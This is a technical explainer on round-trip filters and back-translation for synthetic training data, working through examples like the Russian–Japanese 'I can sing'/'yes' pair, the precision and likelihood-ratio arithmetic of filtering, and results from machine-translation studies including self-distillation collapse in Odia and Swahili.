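# Round-trip and back-translation filters for synthetic training data

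## What a round-trip filter does and how to measure it

A round-trip filter is a quality check for synthetic training data, meaning examples that a model has written in whole or in part. It suits paired data, such as a sentence and its translation, a question and its answer, or an instruction and a response. Often one half of the pair is plentiful and the other is scarce, so developers have a model write the missing half. Some of what the model writes will not match the original half. To find these cases, the filter passes the new half to a model that works in the opposite direction, and keeps the pair only if that model reproduces the original.

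### One pair from start to finish

Imankulova, Sato and Komachi (2017), in *Improving Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation with Filtered Pseudo-parallel Corpus*, wanted to train a system to translate Russian into Japanese, but had only 10,231 sentence pairs. They also had about 160,000 Japanese sentences with no Russian translation. One of these was 歌える ("I can sing"). This sentence is the given side of the pair, meaning the half that already existed.

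The generator, a Japanese-to-Russian model trained on the 10,231 pairs, translated the Japanese sentence for "I can sing" as "да" ("yes"). This output is the generated side of the pair. The pair is bad because a system trained on it would learn to translate "yes" as "I can sing". The checker, a Russian-to-Japanese model trained on the same pairs, then translated the Russian word alone and produced はい ("yes"). This second output is the reconstruction.

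The last step needs a comparison rule to decide whether the reconstruction matches the given side. Imankulova and colleagues used sentence-level BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many words and short word sequences two texts share. The Japanese for "I can sing" and the Japanese for "yes" share no words, so the score was 0.00 and the filter discarded the pair.

For comparison, the same experiment included a filter that used only the Russian side, scoring how likely each sentence was under a language model. It gave "да" a score of 0.94 out of 1. The word is correct Russian, but it is a poor match for the other half of the pair, and the round trip tests how well the two halves match.

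### The rule in general form

Write x for the given side, f for the generator, g for the checker, d for a measure of distance and t for a threshold. The filter keeps the pair (x, f(x)) if

d(x, g(f(x))) ≤ t.

Subtracting a similarity score such as BLEU from 1 turns it into a distance, so "BLEU of at least 0.3" is the same rule as "distance of at most 0.7". To choose the threshold, Imankulova and colleagues tried ten values between 0.1 and 1.0 and picked the one that gave the best translation quality on a separate set of sentences.

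In many applications, both models also take a third text as input. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) uses three models that all read the same passage. The first picks an answer from the passage, the second writes a question for that answer, and the third answers the question. For example, the second model turns the answer "1903" into a question about when the Red Sox first went to the World Series, and the third model answers "1903". Here x is the answer and c is the passage, so the generated question is f(x, c) and the reconstructed answer is g(f(x, c), c).

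The models may also give different outputs on different runs. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) handles this by averaging. The paper grades code models rather than filtering data, but it uses the same kind of round trip. A model describes a piece of code in words, then writes code from the description. For each piece of code, the model generated three descriptions and rebuilt the code once from each. The score is the mean similarity between the original and the rebuilt versions. A filter has to judge each description separately, so it would average only over several reconstructions from the same description.

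The finished pair usually trains a model to go from the generated side to the given side, such as from Russian to Japanese or from question to answer. The checker performs the same task, so the developer is relying on an early, weaker version of the system that the data should improve.

### Four practices with one vocabulary

In back-translation, as Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) used the term in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, a model translates target-language text into the source language, and all the resulting pairs go into training, unchecked, alongside human translations. Only the source side is synthetic, so the system still learns to produce the original target-language sentences. A round-trip filter also translates the synthetic text back and decides whether to keep or discard each pair.

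In dual learning, as Imankulova and colleagues describe it, the round trip provides a feedback signal for training the two models and isn't used to select or reject pairs.

Round-trip translation for paraphrase is nearly the reverse of filtering. Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021), in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, describe how developers translate an English text into, say, French and back to get a differently worded English text with the same label. Paraphrasing uses the reconstruction as training data, whereas filtering uses the generated side and needs the reconstruction only for comparison. A word-for-word reconstruction is therefore useless as a paraphrase, and one of the ten works in the survey's table removes exactly those. Seven of the ten apply no filter. Bayer and colleagues also note that several of these authors call their method "backtranslation", which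 explains much of the confusion in the literature.

### Comparison rules

The rules below run roughly from strict to loose.

| Comparison rule | The pair passes if | Differences that do not count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | the reconstruction and the given side are the same string | none, so a harmless rewording fails |
| Execution | the rebuilt program passes the original's tests, or the rebuilt database query returns the same rows | wording and structure, and any behaviour that the tests or the stored data do not bring out |
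| Word overlap | the two texts share enough words and short phrases | a small word that reverses the meaning, if the rest agrees |
| Embedding distance | numerical representations of the two texts' meaning lie close together | wording, and possibly a detail such as a name or a number |
| A model's judgement | a model that compares the two texts rates them as equivalent | whatever the judging model overlooks or its prompt allows |
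| Retrieval rank | a search with the generated query returns the given document among the first K results | how many other documents match better, up to K − 1 |

All of these rules fit the formula. For exact match, the distance is 0 or 1 and the threshold is 0. For retrieval, which *Promptagator* (2022) uses to filter synthetic search queries, the distance is the document's rank and the threshold is K. The order is only rough because changing the threshold can make most rules stricter or looser, and because some pairs of rules each accept examples that the other rejects. For example, a program with one wrong character may fail every test despite overlapping almost completely with the original, while a thorough rewrite may pass every test with little overlap.

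Exact match works well when the given side is short, like a date or a name, but it rejects a lot of acceptable longer texts. In *FALCON*, Lee, Rumsey and colleagues (2026) checked 100 database queries that a trained model had written and exact match had marked wrong, and found that about a third were acceptable variants. They were grading a model, but a filter with the same rule would also reject such variants. Their less strict alternatives are average string similarity and a score for how much the results of two queries overlap.

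For translations, the evidence favours embeddings over word overlap. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, note that BLEU between a sentence and its round-trip version had proved a poor predictor of translation quality. When they replaced BLEU with embeddings, the round-trip score agreed with human judgements better than any earlier entry in the 2019 quality-estimation task of WMT, a yearly machine-translation contest. The score also depended little on which system translated the text back. *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021) reports the same advantage over word-based measures. These studies measured how well a score tracks translation quality. Most filters have an easier task, because a crude score that ranks two decent translations wrongly may still catch an error such as "yes" for "I can sing".

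### Precision, recall and the ratio that matters

Suppose that a share p of the generated pairs is good before filtering. This is the base rate. Let r be the share of good pairs that pass the filter and s the share of bad pairs that pass. Out of N pairs, pN are good, and prN of those pass; (1 − p)N are bad, and (1 − p)sN of those pass. Precision, the share of kept pairs that are good, is then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)s).

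This is Bayes' rule. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the same expression for the chance that a person with a positive test has the disease. Recall, the share of good pairs that survive, is r.

If 600 of 1,000 pairs are good, a filter that keeps 80% of good pairs (r = 0.8) and 30% of bad ones (s = 0.3) will keep 480 good pairs and 120 bad ones. This raises precision from 60% to 80%, but the filter discards 120 good pairs along with 280 bad ones.

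The effect is easier to see in odds. Before filtering there were 600 good pairs to 400 bad, or 1.5 to 1. Afterwards there are 480 to 120, or 4 to 1. The odds have grown by a factor of about 2.7, which is r/s = 0.8/0.3, and this holds in general:

odds after = odds before × r/s.

So the two pass rates affect the gain in precision only through their ratio. A stricter filter with r = 0.4 and s = 0.15 has the same ratio and also reaches 80%, but it keeps 240 good pairs instead of 480. If r equals s, precision does not change. A filter with r = s = 0.5 would leave 300 good and 200 bad pairs, which is half the data and still 60% good. Lee and colleagues found a case close to this in practice. When they had a 70-billion-parameter model regenerate database queries from the paired questions, the check passed 9.8% of the good pairs and 7.1% of the bad ones.

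In laboratory medicine, r/s is called the positive likelihood ratio, and *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* gives 3 as the usual minimum for a positive diagnosis. The ratio can be lower for training data, because one wrong pair among thousands does less harm than one wrong diagnosis.

The base rate also matters. With the same r and s but only 100 good pairs in 1,000, the filter keeps 80 good pairs and 270 bad ones, so a pair that passes is still more likely to be bad than good. With 950 good pairs in 1,000, it keeps 760 good and 15 bad. Precision rises from 95% to 98%, but the filter discards 190 good pairs to remove 35 bad ones, a loss that may well outweigh the gain.

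In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem in which a filter's effect on training depends only on the ratio of r to s. They study a simple two-class classifier trained on model-written labels, after a filter has passed correct labels with probability r and wrong ones with probability s (φ and ψ in the paper). As the amount of data grows without limit, the classifier's accuracy approaches 100% if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below 1/(1 + s/r), and 0% if it is above. Equivalently, training succeeds if more than half of the kept labels are correct, meaning that precision exceeds 50%. The threshold for wrong labels before filtering is 50% with no filter and about 73% with r = 0.8 and s = 0.3.

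Such a sharp switch occurs only in the idealised setting and will not appear in a language model. The theorem also makes recall irrelevant, since with unlimited data a filter can discard nine good examples in ten without harm, but real data is limited. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) reports that a round-trip filter discarded questions with good answers and that the loss of data significantly hurt one of the models trained on the rest. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), which had GPT-4 answer its own questions a second time, likewise reports that its filter improves precision but may reduce recall.

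To measure r and s for a real filter, someone has to judge a sample of pairs without using the round trip, usually by reading them. The sample must include discarded pairs, because checking only the kept pairs gives the precision but doesn't show whether the filter raised it. Both rates can be calculated from three numbers: the share of all pairs that passed, the share of kept pairs that are good, and the share of discarded pairs that are good. In the worked example these are 60%, 80% and 30%. Good pairs that were kept therefore make up 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the total, and good pairs that were discarded make up 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. These add up to the base rate of 0.6, so the recall is 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. Alberti and colleagues judged 46 kept and 44 discarded examples by hand. Samples of that size show the direction of the effect but leave a wide margin of error around any estimate of r/s.

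### Why a match is not proof

Imankulova and colleagues explicitly assume that if the back-translated sentence resembles the original, the translation in between is appropriate. In the formula, a match raises the probability that a pair is good from p to the precision. That probability would reach 1 only if s were zero, which it is not, because the reconstruction depends on more than the quality of the generated side.

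The checker may not need the generated side. If a passage contains a single date, almost any question that begins with "when" will return that date, even if the date does not answer the question. Allamanis and colleagues measure this effect with a control. They replace the generated description with an empty instruction such as "TODO: Implement." and count how often the checker still rebuilds working code. They call the difference between the two success rates the forward lift. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Google's Gemini Nano 2 completed the round trip 18.9% of the time with a lift of 3.7 points, so it would have succeeded about 15% of the time without a description. For DeepSeekCoder-33B, a larger model specialised in code, the success rate was 40.2% and the lift 30.4 points. A match from DeepSeekCoder-33B is therefore much stronger evidence of a good description than a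 match from Gemini Nano 2. Developers can run the same control on a data filter.

A generator could also copy the side it was given into its output. The checker would then copy it back, and the match would be perfect even though the pair would be useless for training. Allamanis and colleagues consider this unlikely in models with ordinary training, but warn that it can arise naturally if someone trains the models to maximise the round-trip score. The generator and checker can also share errors, making matching mistakes that return the original even though the pair is wrong.

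A good pair can also fail the round trip. A Russian sentence usually has several correct Japanese translations, so if the checker produces a different one from the original, the pair will fail a strict comparison. The checker may also be too weak to recover the original. *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (2020) points out that some high-quality pairs may be difficult for the filtering model. These could be among the most useful pairs to keep if the system being trained is meant to outperform its checker.

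How much developers should worry about this is an empirical question, because there is little theory to guide them so far. Alberti and colleagues called a formal explanation of why the method improves accuracy a key question for future work, and offered only a sketch of one, which they described as speculative.

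## Back-translation in machine translation and why it works without a filter

Back-translation uses only the first half of the round trip, so developers train on all the generated pairs without translating anything back. Some of the pairs are as bad as "yes" for "I can sing", yet the method usually improves translation systems, mainly because the model writes only the input half of each pair and the system learns to produce the other half.

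### The procedure

Suppose that a developer wants an English-to-German system and has some human-translated pairs, plus a much larger collection of German text. The method of Sennrich and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a German-to-English model on the human pairs.
2. Use that model to translate sentences from the German collection into English.
3. Pair each machine-written English sentence with its German original.
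4. Train the English-to-German system on the human and synthetic pairs together, without marking which is which.

The main experiment used 4.2 million human-translated sentence pairs and back-translations of 3.6 million German sentences, chosen at random from 160 million. On the 2015 WMT test, the English-to-German system's BLEU score, multiplied by 100 as is usual in translation research, rose from 22.8 to 25.7. For Turkish to English, with only 320,000 human-translated pairs, the average gain was 2.7 points.

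Part of this gain could come just from training on more German. To test this, they paired German sentences with a placeholder instead of an English translation, so the system was trained to write German but not to translate into it. Its score rose only to 23.2. Most of the gain therefore depended on the machine-written English, despite its errors.

The quality of the back-translated English had only a small effect on the final systems. Sennrich and colleagues translated the same German text with three German-to-English systems that scored 22.3, 25.0 and 28.3 BLEU. The English-to-German systems trained on the results scored 26.0, 26.5 and 26.6, so a six-point difference between the generators led to a difference of only 0.6 in the final systems.

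Fadaee and Monz (2018), in *Back-Translation Sampling by Targeting Difficult Words in Neural Machine Translation*, compared machine-written source sentences with human ones. They split 4.5 million human sentence pairs in half, trained the generator on one half, and used it to generate new source sentences for the other. Adding the resulting pairs improved a German-to-English system by 1.7 to 2.7 BLEU, depending on the test set. Adding the same pairs with their human sources improved it by only 0.3 to 0.7 BLEU more. That difference is a rough upper limit on what a filter could have gained in this experiment, because a filter can only remove bad sources, while the comparison replaced every machine-written source with a human one.

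### Which side the model learns to write

Training adjusts a translation model to make the target sentence more probable given the source sentence. It does this by minimising the loss −log p(b | a), where p(b | a) is the probability that the model assigns to output b after reading input a. The loss falls as this probability rises.

As before, x is the given side and f(x) is the generated side. In back-translation, x is a sentence in the target language, and the loss is

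L(back-translation) = −log p(x | f(x)).

The model reads machine-written text and learns to write the human sentence. In self-distillation, a model trains on its own translations. Here x is a sentence in the source language, and the loss is

L(self-distillation) = −log p(f(x) | x).

Back-translation and self-distillation both start from a human sentence and a machine translation of it. Back-translation uses the translation as the training input, while self-distillation uses it as the target output.

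With the bad pair from the Russian–Japanese experiment, back-translation would train the Russian-to-Japanese system to translate the Russian word for "yes" as "I can sing". The translation is wrong, but it is correct Japanese, and any human pairs containing the Russian word would help correct the mistake. Self-distillation would train the Japanese-to-Russian model to translate "I can sing" as "yes", reinforcing a mistake it already makes.

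Many bad source sentences probably do even less harm than this one. If the generator drops a word or scrambles a phrase, the system learns an odd response to an input that few users will ever type.

Sennrich and colleagues expected human-written targets to make training more robust to translation errors. Fadaee and Monz ran a small test of which side should be synthetic. They started with an English-to-German system trained on 4.5 million human pairs and added about as many synthetic ones. Machine-written German targets improved the system by 1.2 to 2.0 BLEU, and machine-written English sources improved it by 2.4 to 2.8. The two sets came from different original texts, which may explain part of the difference. The results still show that machine-written targets can help when the model that writes them is already good.

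Back-translation does need sources that carry some information about their targets. If the source f(x) had nothing to do with the target x, the model could learn only which target sentences are common, as in the placeholder experiment. Sennrich and colleagues found that with too many placeholder pairs, the system stopped using the source sentence properly.

Too much synthetic data can also lower translation quality. In Fadaee and Monz's German-to-English experiments, four synthetic pairs for every human pair raised BLEU on the 2014 test from 26.7 to 29.1, but ten lowered it to 22.8. Developers can reduce this risk by repeating the human pairs more often during training, so they may not need to discard synthetic ones.

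The same argument applies to instruction backtranslation, in which a model writes the instruction that an existing text would answer, because the target is still human text.

### Cleaner sources are not always more useful

A translation model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and there are several ways to turn those probabilities into a sentence. Beam search keeps a few of the most probable partial translations at each step and returns the most probable complete translation it finds. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability, which gives more varied but less accurate translations.

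*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov et al., 2018) compared these methods for English to German, using 5.2 million human pairs and 24 million synthetic ones. It also tested deliberately damaging the beam-search output by deleting a tenth of the words, replacing another tenth with a filler and shuffling words by up to three positions. The paper measured how predictable the English sources were by their perplexity under a language model, which is higher for less predictable text. Human-written English had a perplexity of 75.

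| How the English sources were made | Average BLEU of the final system | Perplexity of the sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No synthetic pairs | 31.00 | – |
| Beam search | 31.78 | 72 |
| Sampling from the ten most probable words | 32.94 | 87 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 33.51 | 500 |
| Beam search with added noise | 33.43 | 2,824 |

The best systems were trained on the two least natural kinds of source sentence. In one example, sampling added "Mr President" to the start of a translation, although the German sentence addressed nobody. Training on such sources still raised BLEU by 1.7 points more than training on beam-search output.

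Edunov and colleagues attribute the result to variety. Beam search produces very regular sentences, which the system soon learns to translate back almost perfectly, so further training on them improves it little. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) offers some support, reporting that combining back-translations from several sources improved a translation model by making the back-translations more diverse.

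Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, argue instead that noise helps mainly by letting the system recognize which sources are synthetic. They put a reserved tag in front of each synthetic source without adding noise. For English to German, this scored 34.8 BLEU, against 34.7 with noise and 33.1 with neither. For English to French, where they ran each setting only once, plain back-translation lowered the average from 32.8 to 29.2, while tagging the same pairs, without removing any, raised it to 34.1.

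Sampling lost its advantage when human data was scarce. Edunov and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80,000 human pairs and found that beam search worked better. The generator trained on those pairs scored only 13.5 BLEU, compared with 28.3 for the one trained on 5.2 million. They think its back-translations were already so poor that the extra noise from sampling did more harm than good. With 640,000 pairs, sampling was already better than beam search.

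These results complicate the case for filtering. A round-trip filter keeps sources from which a checker can recover the original, so it would probably favour beam-search output over sampled sentences with invented words. In a large dataset, the pairs it keeps could be the less useful ones. This is an inference, since Edunov and colleagues did not run such a filter. Still, a pair counted as "good" when calculating precision and recall may be an accurate translation without being a useful training example.

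Hard words raise a similar problem. Fadaee and Monz found that back-translation helped most with words the system had trouble predicting. When they chose German-to-English training sentences that contained more of these words, BLEU was 1.2 to 1.5 points higher than with randomly chosen sentences. A strict filter whose checker is no better than that system might discard many of these sentences.

A preference for clean sources makes more sense when there is little human data. Imankulova and colleagues designed their round-trip BLEU filter for such a case, with about 10,000 human-translated sentence pairs.

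### Back-translation with language models

Large language models start from a different position. They can already write fluent English before anyone trains them to translate, but many know little of languages such as Odia, which is spoken in eastern India. Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, tested whether back-translation still helps in this situation. Their main experiments used LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, to translate between English and either Odia or Swahili. For each language they had 1,000 translated pairs, 40,000 unpaired sentences in that language and 40,000 in English. They compared several ways to use this data:

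- **Fine-tuning** trains the model on the 1,000 pairs alone. A second version uses 10,000 pairs for reference.
- **Continued pretraining** first trains the model to predict the unpaired sentences as ordinary text, then fine-tunes it on the 1,000 pairs.
- **Self-distillation** has the model translate the unpaired sentences and train on its own translations, three times over.
- **Back-translation**, in a version called BackTransLLM, has the model translate the unpaired sentences and learn to recover the originals.

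BackTransLLM uses one model to translate in both directions. Each cycle begins with a training step on translated pairs. The model then translates a batch of unpaired sentences and trains on recovering them, and it repeats this four times before switching direction. Because the same model produces the intermediate translations, they improve as it does.

In this round trip, recovering the original is the training task, and no pair is rejected. The training algorithm treats each intermediate translation as a fixed input, so it does not directly reward the model for writing translations that are easy to reverse, such as copies. According to Bathla and colleagues, Attia and Aji (2026) instead use the round trip in reinforcement learning, training an existing translation system to reconstruct English sentences without parallel data.

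The tables below give two scores, both out of 100. XCOMET-XXL is a trained model that rates a translation by comparing it with the source and a reference translation. ChrF++ measures how much the translation overlaps with the reference in characters and words. The in-domain test sentences come from the same collection as the training pairs, while Flores-200 is a separate, human-translated test set.

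**Odia (XCOMET-XXL / ChrF++)**

| Method | Into Odia, in-domain | Into Odia, Flores-200 | Into English, in-domain | Into English, Flores-200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 20.09 / 7.18 | 20.81 / 4.95 | 16.80 / 17.78 | 16.96 / 19.41 |
| Fine-tuning, 1,000 pairs | 42.05 / 25.13 | 30.60 / 18.03 | 45.24 / 46.58 | 40.94 / 37.41 |
| Fine-tuning, 10,000 pairs | 64.33 / 40.91 | 37.87 / 21.73 | 61.51 / 59.70 | 47.07 / 39.26 |
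| Continued pretraining | 58.67 / 34.17 | 37.22 / 20.43 | 57.33 / 54.59 | 51.14 / 41.40 |
| Self-distillation | invalid / 0.54 | invalid / 1.08 | 15.19 / 14.21 | 15.27 / 14.21 |
| Back-translation, sampling | 66.34 / 41.32 | 39.04 / 22.25 | 54.94 / 55.19 | 38.87 / 34.92 |
| Back-translation, beam search | 72.62 / 45.36 | 44.39 / 24.79 | 63.04 / 61.30 | 52.01 / 43.10 |

**Swahili (XCOMET-XXL / ChrF++)**

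| Method | Into Swahili, in-domain | Into Swahili, Flores-200 | Into English, in-domain | Into English, Flores-200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 38.83 / 36.77 | 35.05 / 38.86 | 57.56 / 44.26 | 59.20 / 48.51 |
| Fine-tuning, 1,000 pairs | 42.12 / 39.10 | 35.41 / 37.97 | 60.05 / 46.13 | 56.90 / 46.06 |
| Fine-tuning, 10,000 pairs | 57.38 / 45.27 | 45.54 / 40.56 | 66.11 / 49.13 | 58.46 / 46.24 |
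| Continued pretraining | 46.53 / 39.27 | 38.38 / 36.95 | 67.16 / 49.07 | 63.90 / 48.66 |
| Self-distillation | 34.39 / 32.64 | 32.44 / 35.09 | 42.03 / 38.32 | 44.44 / 41.64 |
| Back-translation, sampling | 62.92 / 47.17 | 53.18 / 43.17 | 62.65 / 48.68 | 56.15 / 47.36 |
| Back-translation, beam search | 67.15 / 49.13 | 56.82 / 45.79 | 68.56 / 51.07 | 63.40 / 50.64 |

Back-translation with beam search beat fine-tuning on ten times as many pairs on all 16 measures. It also beat continued pretraining on all but one, the XCOMET-XXL score for Swahili into English on Flores-200. However, the comparison did not equalise computing time. A back-translation run with beam search took about 72 hours on eight GPUs, while continued pretraining took 12 hours on two, so back-translation used about 24 times as many GPU-hours.

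Back-translation needed some translated pairs. With sampling, its XCOMET-XXL score into Odia on the in-domain test was 23.10 with no pairs, 57.66 with 100 and 66.34 with 1,000. More unpaired text gave diminishing returns, and doubling it from 40,000 to 80,000 sentences per language added only 1.6 points.

Bathla and colleagues also tried Assamese, Sanskrit and Amharic, and a second model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Across the five low-resource languages and both models, back-translation with sampling raised XCOMET-XXL scores for translation into the low-resource language by 16% to 173% over fine-tuning on the same pairs. The median gain was 44%, compared with 7% for translation into English. Three annotators ranked translations of 110 English sentences into Odia and 110 into Sanskrit without knowing which system had produced each translation. Each annotator ranked back-translation first on average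 in both languages, ahead of fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs.

### Where poor sources do harm

Beam search did much better than sampling, raising XCOMET-XXL by 5.4 to 13.1 points for Odia and by 3.6 to 7.3 for Swahili. This fits the earlier result with 80,000 pairs, although the sampling here favoured probable words much more strongly than unrestricted sampling does.

The gain was largest for translation into English on Flores-200. When the model learns to translate from Odia into English, its synthetic sources are in Odia, which it writes badly. With sampling, these sources lowered the Flores-200 score, even though the English targets were written by humans. The score fell from 40.94 with fine-tuning alone to 38.87, and for Qwen it fell from 30.99 to 24.55.

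More translated pairs did not solve the problem either. When Bathla and colleagues added 40,000 unpaired sentences per language to 10,000 pairs, again with sampling, the in-domain score into Odia rose from 64.33 to 72.04. But the scores into English fell, from 61.51 to 57.48 in-domain and from 47.07 to 35.93 on Flores-200. A filter seems most likely to help in cases like this, where the generator is weak in the source language and the developer already has good pairs. However, better generation, such as beam search, can achieve some of the same benefit without discarding any text.

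### When the model trains on its own output

Self-distillation failed in both languages. For Swahili, the model was worse after training than before on all eight measures. For Odia, 99% of the model's translations into the language contained no Odia script after three cycles. Most were in English, and 22% were copies of the English source.

XCOMET-XXL did not detect the collapse because it does not check which language a translation is in. It gave the collapsed outputs scores of 29.60 to 42.27, well above the untrained model's 20.09 and 20.81. ChrF++ fell from 7.18 to 0.54 on the in-domain test, and Bathla and colleagues treated the XCOMET-XXL scores as invalid. Copies of the source can also pass a round-trip filter, so such a filter needs a separate language check.

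Self-distillation can work when the model starts out stronger. In *CycleDistill*, Halder, Jayakumar and Dabre (2025) used it to train models of up to 9 billion parameters to translate Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam into English. They report average first-cycle gains of 20 to 30 points on chrF, a character-overlap score. For example, Gemma 2 9B went from 41.4 to 61.1 for Bengali when prompted without examples.

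The gains were not always stable. In one setting, LLaMA 3.1 8B improved from 22.8 to 46.2 for Malayalam by the second cycle, then dropped to 17.8 after the third. Halder and colleagues warn that errors in one cycle can compound in the next, with losses of up to 30 to 40 points. They found no improvement for Manipuri, which their models could not translate to begin with.

Bathla and colleagues used a smaller model and had to choose several training settings that the CycleDistill paper does not specify. Their result shows that using a weak model's own output as its training target is risky, but not that self-distillation always fails.

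Most of the "original" Odia text behind these results, however, was not written by people. Bathla and colleagues note that its main source, the VaqasAI collection, contains translations from English by Gemini, Google's language model. This affects the training pairs, the unpaired Odia sentences and the in-domain test, so some of the in-domain gain into Odia may come from learning to write like Gemini. The gain on the human-translated Flores-200 test was smaller, from 30.60 with fine-tuning to 44.39 with back-translation and beam search, compared with 42.05 to 72.62 in-domain. Back-translation may therefore be protected by target text that is better than the model's own output, whether or not a person wrote it.

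## Filtering machine-translated pairs by translating them back

Back-translated data can make a translation system worse when the model that generated it is weak. Imankulova and colleagues had so few human-translated pairs that adding all their back-translated sentences lowered the BLEU score of their Russian-to-Japanese system from 18.7 to 17.1. Keeping only the 6% of synthetic pairs that passed the filter raised the score to 19.7. But for German to English, where they had 4.5 million human pairs, the same filter gave worse results than no filter at every threshold they tried.

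### How BLEU can reject a correct translation

BLEU compares a candidate text, here the reconstruction, with a reference text, here the given side. For each n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the candidate's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty B that falls below 1 when the candidate is shorter than the reference:

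BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

In this basic version, the whole score is zero if any one share is zero. This often happens with short sentences, because one different word in the middle can leave no matching three-word or four-word sequences.

Imankulova and colleagues ran their procedure in several rounds, so the Japanese sentence なぜ遅刻したのですか。 ("Why were you late?") received more than one Russian translation. In the second round the generator produced "почему ты опоздал?", which is correct. The checker translated this back as なぜそんな遅れたの?, roughly "Why so late?", with a different word for being late and a more casual ending. In the third round the generator produced "почему ты сделал?" ("Why did you do it?"), which is wrong, and the checker returned なぜそんなことをしたのですか。 ("Why did you do such a thing?").

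The match counts in the table are based on splitting the original into eight units (なぜ / 遅刻 / し / た / の / です / か / 。) and splitting the reconstructions the same way.

| Length of sequence | Matches after the correct Russian | Matches after the wrong Russian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 10 |
| 2 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0.00 | 0.54 |

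Imankulova and colleagues report almost the same scores, 0.00 and 0.53. The wrong translation scores well because its reconstruction and the original share the word for "why" and the polite question ending, although their verbs differ. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter discards the correct pair and keeps the wrong one.

### Results in four translation directions

The filter can still help if such cases are rarer than the errors it removes. Imankulova and colleagues tested it with three amounts of human data. For each direction, the table shows the threshold that did best on the development set and the BLEU scores (multiplied by 100) on the test set.

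| Direction | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs | Threshold | Share kept | Human pairs only | All synthetic pairs added | Filtered pairs added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian to Japanese | 10,231 | 160,760 | 0.3 | 5.7% | 18.71 | 17.05 | 19.69 |
| Japanese to Russian | 10,231 | 75,401 | 0.3 | 2.8% | 9.53 | 9.01 | 13.34 |
| French to Malagasy | 106,406 | 105,570 | 0.1 | 43.7% | 15.15 | 14.80 | 16.27 |
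| German to English | 4,535,522 | 4,208,439 | 0.2 | 66.8% | 20.58 | 24.86 | 24.13 |

For Russian to Japanese, filtering gained 2.6 points over using all the synthetic pairs, but 1.7 of those points only reversed the harm from the bad pairs, and the gain over human pairs alone was 1.0. Japanese to Russian gained 3.8 points over human pairs alone from only about 2,100 extra pairs. These came from Tatoeba, the same collection as the training and test sentences, which may explain the large gain from so few pairs. Both test sets had only 500 sentences.

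For Russian to Japanese, the choice of threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 mattered little. Raising it across that range cut the share of pairs kept from 10.3% to 1.8%, but the test score stayed between 19.4 and 20.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing the roughly 90% of pairs that scored below 0.1. A threshold of 1.0 left only 634 synthetic pairs, and the test score fell back to 18.5, about the same as with human pairs alone.

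For German to English, unfiltered back-translation added 4.3 points, and the filter removed some of that gain. This fits the earlier finding that noisy sources can be useful when human data is plentiful. Imankulova and colleagues conclude that the filter helps more when the starting system is weaker.

They also tried to recover some of the discarded sentences. After the first round, they used the improved models to retranslate the rejected Japanese sentences, filtered the new pairs and retrained. The development score rose from 20.6 to 21.5, but the same model's test score fell from 19.7 to 19.2, and a third round did not improve the development score further. Some translations improved. "Have you heard the news?" was first translated into Russian as a question about seeing something in English, then as one about getting a radio, and finally as one about receiving the news, which passed the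 filter with a score of 0.77. The translation of the sentence about being late got worse.

Imankulova and colleagues extended the work in a 2019 journal article, *Filtered Pseudo-Parallel Corpus Improves Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*. Adjeisah, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pseudotext Injection and Advance Filtering of Low-Resource Corpus for Neural Machine Translation*, quote that article's scores as 15.56 for Japanese to Russian and 26.23 for German to English. Their own system compares the original and the reconstruction using word embeddings instead of BLEU, and scored 18.45 and 29.31. But they also changed the translation model and added two other filters, and they didn't test the embedding comparison alone. Their German to English score was slightly below the 29.5 they quote for unfiltered back-translation.

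### Weighting pairs instead of discarding them

A fixed threshold is hard to use while the models are still learning, as in unsupervised machine translation, which uses no human-translated pairs. The system first learns from separate collections of text in the two languages, then trains in both directions at once, with each direction producing synthetic sources for the other. Early translations are so poor that a threshold suited to the end of training would reject nearly all of them.

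Khatri and Bhattacharyya (2020), in *Filtering Back-Translated Data in Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, therefore keep every pair and give it a weight. Training proceeds in batches of 32 sentences. If uᵢ is the round-trip BLEU of sentence i, its weight is

wᵢ = uᵢ / (sum of u over the batch),

and the training loss for that sentence is multiplied by wᵢ. Suppose that a batch has four sentences with scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Their weights are then also 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the first has six times the influence of the third, and the last has none. If the scores are 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 and 0, the weights are exactly the same. The method ranks pairs within a batch but has no way to mark a whole batch as bad.

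Khatri and Bhattacharyya added the weights to two existing systems, XLM and MASS, and translated French, German and Romanian to and from English. With XLM, five of the six directions improved by a statistically significant 0.4 to 0.7 BLEU, while English to German fell by 0.9. With MASS, no direction gained more than 0.1, and four fell slightly.

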